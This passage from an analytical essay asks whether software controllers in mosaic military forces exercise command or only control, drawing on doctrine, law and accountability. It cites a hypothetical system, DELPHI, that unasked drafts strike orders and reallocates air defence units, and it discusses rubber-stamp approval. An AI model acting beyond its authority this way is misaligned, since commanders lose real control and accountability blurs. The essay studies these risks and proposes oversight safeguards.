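A new force package is only an idea until a commander approves it. Pigeau and McCann might say that whoever invents an unusual combination of units is commanding, but the Army's and the law's accounts of command are more useful here because they leave command with the person who can turn the idea into an order. Decision rights are less clear, since a commander can reject a package on the screen but can't pick one that never appears there.

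Tactics raise the same problem more strongly. Players in the 2020 wargames couldn't rewrite a plan, so they had to accept the controller's tactics or run the controller again. But a ship's crew can also suggest tactics in its bid, so the controller could select a tactic it didn't invent.

Issuing orders is one of the easiest functions to defend as control, even though it sounds like the essence of command. Pigeau and McCann say that an officer who passes on an order unchanged is controlling, and the same should apply to software until it adds something to the order. Suppose the commander approves a plan to screen the convoy to the north, and the controller then moves the drone's patrol line ten miles closer to save fuel. If the plan didn't provide for that, the controller has altered the order to suit the situation, which Pigeau and McCann count as commanding.

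Clark and colleagues want units to change roles during an operation as well as before it. A drone might start as a sensor, then become a communications relay and later a decoy. If the plan includes a rule that the nearest drone becomes a decoy when missiles approach, the controller is following the plan. If the controller comes up with this use on its own, it is changing the plan in a way nobody anticipated. The Army's definition of decision making covers adjusting a plan during an operation, so by that test somebody has to exercise command in both cases, at least by approving the rule beforehand.

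Many small changes can also add up to a large one that nobody decided to make. The Army warns that a series of apparently unrelated decisions can change the level of risk without the commander noticing, and gives the example of a unit that keeps losing subunits to other efforts until it can no longer do its job. Suppose the convoy has eight escorts, and removing each one raises the chance of losing a merchant ship by two percentage points. If the commander lets the controller make any change that adds no more than three points, it can remove five escorts one at a time and add ten points of risk without exceeding the limit. The commander could prevent this by also limiting the total added risk.

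Setting tasks counts as command under all four tests, and Clark and colleagues exclude it from their proposal. If software did set tasks, Pigeau and McCann, who reserve command for humans, would have to either say that an act of command had occurred without anyone commanding or trace the act back to the person who let the software do it.

### Choosing who commands

Grouping units under commanders is the hardest function to justify as control rather than command. For Pigeau and McCann, the chain of command is a control structure, and creating such a structure is an act of command. A controller that forms a new cell and puts an officer in charge of it has created part of a chain of command, so by their definition it has exercised command.

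In their table, carrying out a procedure someone wrote earlier is controlling, so one could argue that the controller is only controlling. But the same argument would apply to every program. Pigeau and McCann point out that algorithms don't set their own starting conditions, so a person has always done some of the work before the program runs. If that earlier work were enough to make the result control, no software could ever do anything else, and the table wouldn't help decide what to automate.

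It seems better to ask how much choice the procedure left to the software. "If the frigate loses contact with the drone, the patrol ship takes over" leaves it no choice once contact is lost. But suppose the procedure is "Form cells that can communicate and keep related tasks together." With 12 units and three available officers, there are 3^12, or 531,441, ways to assign the units, and many of them may satisfy the rule. The software would have to choose among those that do, and its choice could affect the battle.

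The choice has such a large effect because it determines whose judgement will govern a unit. Suppose the officer on the frigate would risk the drone to finish searching the strait and the officer on the patrol ship would not. If the controller puts the drone under the patrol ship, the search ends, even though the controller has no information about either officer's temperament and doesn't decide whether to risk the drone.

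Army doctrine gives two answers about whether organising forces belongs to command or to control. Its definition of command includes "organizing" forces, but a passage on control says that the right approach to control lets forces rapidly change their "task organization", meaning which units belong to which headquarters. The two are consistent if people do the reorganising, because control is then limited to showing that the organisation no longer suits the situation and offering alternatives, from which a commander chooses. A machine controller that detects the problem and also makes the change is exercising command as well as control.

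Alberts and Hayes would be more lenient, since they count changing people's roles during an operation as control as long as the intent stays the same. By that standard, the controller could replace a cell's commander during a battle without exercising command.

The legal test is the least flexible, since it requires an order or a rule that a commander approved in advance. Clark and colleagues write that control systems would "automatically align forces to the commanders" they can communicate with. In their design, commanders review courses of action, but they describe no similar review of how forces are aligned. Adding one would be difficult because the controller splits the force when communications fail, which is when a senior commander is hardest to reach.

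Militaries already have a way to transfer command when nobody can ask the commander. If a commander is killed or incapacitated, the second in command normally takes over, though in higher headquarters the operations order can name a different successor. The Army expects seconds in command to follow the situation closely enough to take over at any time. A mosaic force could use the same kind of list in its rule for transferring units. The drone might pass from the frigate to the patrol ship and then to a shore station, and the controller would only detect which of them could still reach the drone. On nearly any test, the controller would be exercising control rather than command. However, a list would give up some of the flexibility that Clark and colleagues want, since the best officer for the drone might not be on it.

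### Does a staff command?

The best argument that machine control does not become command is that human staffs have long done most of this work. They put together force packages, compare tactics, draft the task organisation and send out orders. The Army even lets trusted staff members make routine decisions within the commander's intent. Nobody thinks the operations officer has taken command of the division, because the commander set the limits, approved the plan and remains responsible for it.

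Software has already taken over some staff work on these terms. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff 2026), a study for the US Army War College, cites a Georgetown University report on the XVIII Airborne Corps, whose fire support staff used AI to do with 20 people work that had taken many more during the Iraq War. Existing theories of command could still explain who was in charge.

On this view, the software's ability also doesn't matter. A brilliant staff officer has no more legal authority than a dull one, so software that invents brilliant plans is still doing staff work. This argument is persuasive if command means authority, but it fails under Pigeau and McCann's definition. They would say that a staff officer who creates a new plan is commanding, whatever the officer's formal role. Supporters of machine control therefore can't combine the staff comparison with that definition without some adjustment.

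The comparison also omits much of what makes a staff useful. The Army expects staff officers to tell commanders what they believe, even when it is unwelcome, and always to remember that their recommendations affect soldiers. A commander can ask an operations officer, "Would you do this if it were your ship?" and learn something from whether the officer hesitates. A controller can display the planned movements and the estimated chance of success, and a more capable one could perhaps explain why it rejected the alternatives, but neither has a career or conscience at stake in the answer.

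Staff officers, like the lieutenant to whom a commander delegates, also answer for their own part in a decision. Software can't, so the Army's practice of delegating to staffs is only a partial precedent for delegating to software.

Using the same program everywhere also changes the pattern of errors. Suppose a force has 20 cells and each human staff has an independent 5 per cent chance of misreading a certain kind of order. On average one staff will misread it, and the others may notice that something is wrong. If all 20 cells use the same software, and it has a 5 per cent chance of misreading the order, the average is still one, but whenever one cell misreads the order, all 20 do. The controller's tendencies would therefore affect the whole force, much as doctrine does, whereas a staff officer's habits affect only one headquarters.

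Commanders do not always question their staffs, and staff officers are not always candid. Many tired commanders must have signed plans they barely read. The staff comparison is strongest for a large headquarters where people check the controller's proposals before the commander sees them. The very junior commanders in Clark and colleagues' proposal would have hardly any staff, so the comparison is weakest for them, and they would need the software most.

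### Approval without a decision

A person who directs forces without holding the formal position has de facto command. Software could gain something similar if its choices determined what forces did and people were unlikely to change them, even if a commander approved every plan.

James Johnson, a scholar at the University of Aberdeen, argues in *The AI Commander* (2024) that AI systems will probably become strategic actors in war, "whether by conscious choice or inadvertently". The inadvertent route is more worrying for the mosaic proposal, because it doesn't require anyone to give up the principle of human command. Johnson's earlier article, *The AI Commander Problem*, covers the psychology of people working with machines as well as the ethics and politics. A European Leadership Network commentary describes a "de facto AI commander" as the logical end of the belief that people are the weak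 point in fast, automated warfare.

Pigeau and McCann note that people can stop being creative and function as extensions of an existing control system. They don't think this is always bad, since following a procedure is often sensible. But in their terms, a commander who approves whatever plans the machine produces would be controlling, not commanding.

An invented scenario in Military Strategy Magazine shows how quickly machine control might become command. Without being asked, a planning system called DELPHI shows a commander that it has drafted strike orders, allocated air defence units to a different threat and prepared a notification to NATO, all on the assumption that she will agree. Her staff wait for her decision. Drafting the orders and the notification is ordinary staff work, though premature here. Allocating the air defence units may go further. She can still refuse easily if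 the system has only reserved them in a plan, but if they have already changed their task, she would have to reverse a decision the machine made.

Besides speed, another danger is that a commander may approve an order too general to count as a decision. "Use available forces as necessary" hardly limits a controller. But a general rule can be a real act of command if the commander understands what it will do. An order to recall every drone with less than two hours' fuel applies to cases the commander will never see, but the commander has still decided what happens in them.

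A high approval rate doesn't prove that the controller is in command either. Players accepted most proposals in the 2020 wargames with little questioning, but a commander should accept most proposals if most are good. A better test is whether the commander would have rejected a bad one. Suppose a controller makes 200 proposals during an exercise, and the organisers secretly put serious flaws in 10 of them. A commander who catches nine is still deciding, even while approving nearly all the rest. If the commander catches only one, the approvals are little more than a formality. The organisers would also have to count how many good proposals the commander rejected, because someone could catch every flawed proposal by refusing everything.

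### Would software be any good at command?

In *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2023), Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen claim that predictions of AI making or assisting command decisions are mistaken about both AI and war. They argue that war demands abductive logic, while machine learning relies on inductive logic, and that more data or computing power will not turn inductive logic into abductive logic.

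Induction means generalising from past cases. If 49 of the last 50 vessels that turned towards a convoy were fishing boats, the next one probably is too. Abduction means inferring an explanation for puzzling evidence. If the vessel has turned off its radio beacon, is zigzagging and has no nets out, a commander may suspect that it is laying mines, even if no vessel has done so in that strait before. The suspicion could be wrong, but it gives the commander something specific to check.

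Their argument seems most relevant to setting tasks and noticing when a task has lost its purpose, both of which Clark and colleagues leave to people. It matters less for working out which drone can arrive first. The controller would also search through combinations of units and simulate the results, so it wouldn't depend only on machine learning. Grouping tasks is harder to place, because Clark and colleagues want related tasks under one commander, and somebody has to recognise that a zigzagging vessel in the strait and a delayed convoy are related.

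Pfaff thinks AI is particularly valuable in supporting abductive reasoning. In his opening example, a model flags a group of armoured vehicles because they are too spread out for defence and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby, and the model searches for radio signals and supply movements that would fit either explanation. This counts against the claim that AI can't help with abduction at all. But the example is hypothetical, and the soldiers think of both explanations. Pfaff says elsewhere that such systems can generate candidate explanations themselves, which would challenge Hunter and Bowen more directly.

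Even if Hunter and Bowen are right, software could still end up in command, because people often give jobs to unsuitable candidates. Johnson appears to hold both views. He argued in Defence Studies that AI cannot reliably or safely complement humans, let alone replace them, in understanding the strategic environment, and that growing dependence on AI makes human involvement more important. His book's prediction that AI will become a strategic actor is compatible with this, since a machine could exercise some command despite being bad at it.

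More recent writers mostly want to keep the final judgement with people. In Pfaff's division, humans understand, judge, prioritise and accept responsibility, while AI computes, predicts, classifies and matches patterns. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) considers COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates courses of action, and argues that AI should be a tool and not the definitive decision maker. That is close to the mosaic paper's position. The aim is reasonable, but it doesn't help much in identifying when a tool has started to make the decisions. Pfaff comes closer to this problem when he observes that AI shapes what people see, what they notice and how plausible they find it. A commander who makes the final judgement may therefore still depend on which three plans the software displayed.

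### Whose rule is it?

As in the drone and boat examples, the controller's allocation rule can determine where units go even when the commander's order stays the same. The commander, the designer or the official who accepted the software could each be said to command through that rule.

The designer has the most influence over how the rule works. In Pigeau and McCann's table, writing a new control process is commanding, and they don't restrict commanding to commanders. But they define command as an expression of will to accomplish *the* mission, and a designer who wrote the rule five years earlier knew nothing about this convoy. The designer also has no authority over the frigate, and so seems closer to someone who writes a standard procedure than to an officer who decides to use it.

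The official who accepts the software decides that it is good enough for service, usually on the basis of tests. An average test result can conceal a high failure rate in particular conditions. Suppose the controller assigns forces well in 950 of 1,000 simulated missions. If 100 of the 1,000 missions involved heavy jamming and 40 of the 50 failures happened in them, the controller fails 40 per cent of the time under heavy jamming and about 1 per cent of the time otherwise. The official may have been right to accept the software, but a commander who expects jamming needs to know the failure rate under jamming.

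Pfaff gives another reason not to rely on test records alone. An analyst can check whether software correctly identified a tank, but a plan is harder to check. Nobody can know beforehand whether it will work, and the result may be misleading, since the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a false correlation can succeed with some luck.

Of the three, only the commander both has authority over the forces and knows the mission. The commander is therefore the best candidate to own the rule, provided he or she knows what it trades away and can change it. A setting that showed how much escort safety the controller would give up for a better search would meet this condition. If the rule is hidden or fixed, the commander adopts the designer's preference without knowing it. It then seems more accurate to say that nobody commanded that part of the decision than to say that the programmer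 did.

This suggests a fairly natural division of responsibility. The designer should answer for whether the rule works as described, the official for whether it suits the kinds of mission the force will face, and the commander for using it on this mission with these settings. This division works only if they tell each other what they need to know. If the designer never mentions that the rule ignores cumulative risk, the official and the commander are left responsible for a choice they didn't know existed.

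### Answering for the result

A commander's responsibility for everything the command does includes what it does under machine control. If the controller moves the boat into the strait and an attacker then sinks a merchant ship, the convoy's commander is accountable, whether or not he or she studied the plan. Commanders can be accountable for decisions they didn't make. For example, a navy can hold a captain accountable when a ship runs aground while the captain is asleep.

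Punishment usually requires more. American military law covers dereliction of duty, which can include neglect as well as deliberate failure. A commander who spent a whole day approving plans without reading them might be guilty of it. The case would be much harder to make against one who had 15 seconds to decide, followed the training and relied on software the military had certified.

The law on war crimes already recognises de facto command, but only by human beings. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a commander or someone "effectively acting as a military commander" can be guilty of crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States hasn't joined the court, but the principle is much older than the treaty. The principle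 assumes that a subordinate committed a crime, and a program can't have criminal intent. If a controller's mistake leads to an unlawful attack that no person intended, there may be no crime by a subordinate for the commander to have prevented. Prosecutors would then have to look at what the commander did directly, such as using software that he or she knew to be dangerous.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that much of the ethical anxiety about military AI is misplaced, because artillery, strategic bombing and precision weapons had already distanced those who use force from its consequences. This is a fair reply to the view that remoteness began with AI, but it is less convincing about allocation. Artillery moved the gunner away from the target, but an officer still chose which battery would fire and could explain the choice. A machine controller can distance the commander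 from that choice.

Pigeau and McCann's warning about automation applies here, because the commander may keep the responsibility but lose much of the authority. Ship captains have a partial remedy that needs no new law. Before going to bed, a captain writes night orders telling the watch what to do and when to call, for example if another vessel will pass within two miles. The captain is responsible for what happens overnight partly because he or she chose those conditions. A commander could write similar instructions for a controller, requiring it to wake someone before it removes the convoy's last escort or puts a unit under an officer who isn't on the approved list.
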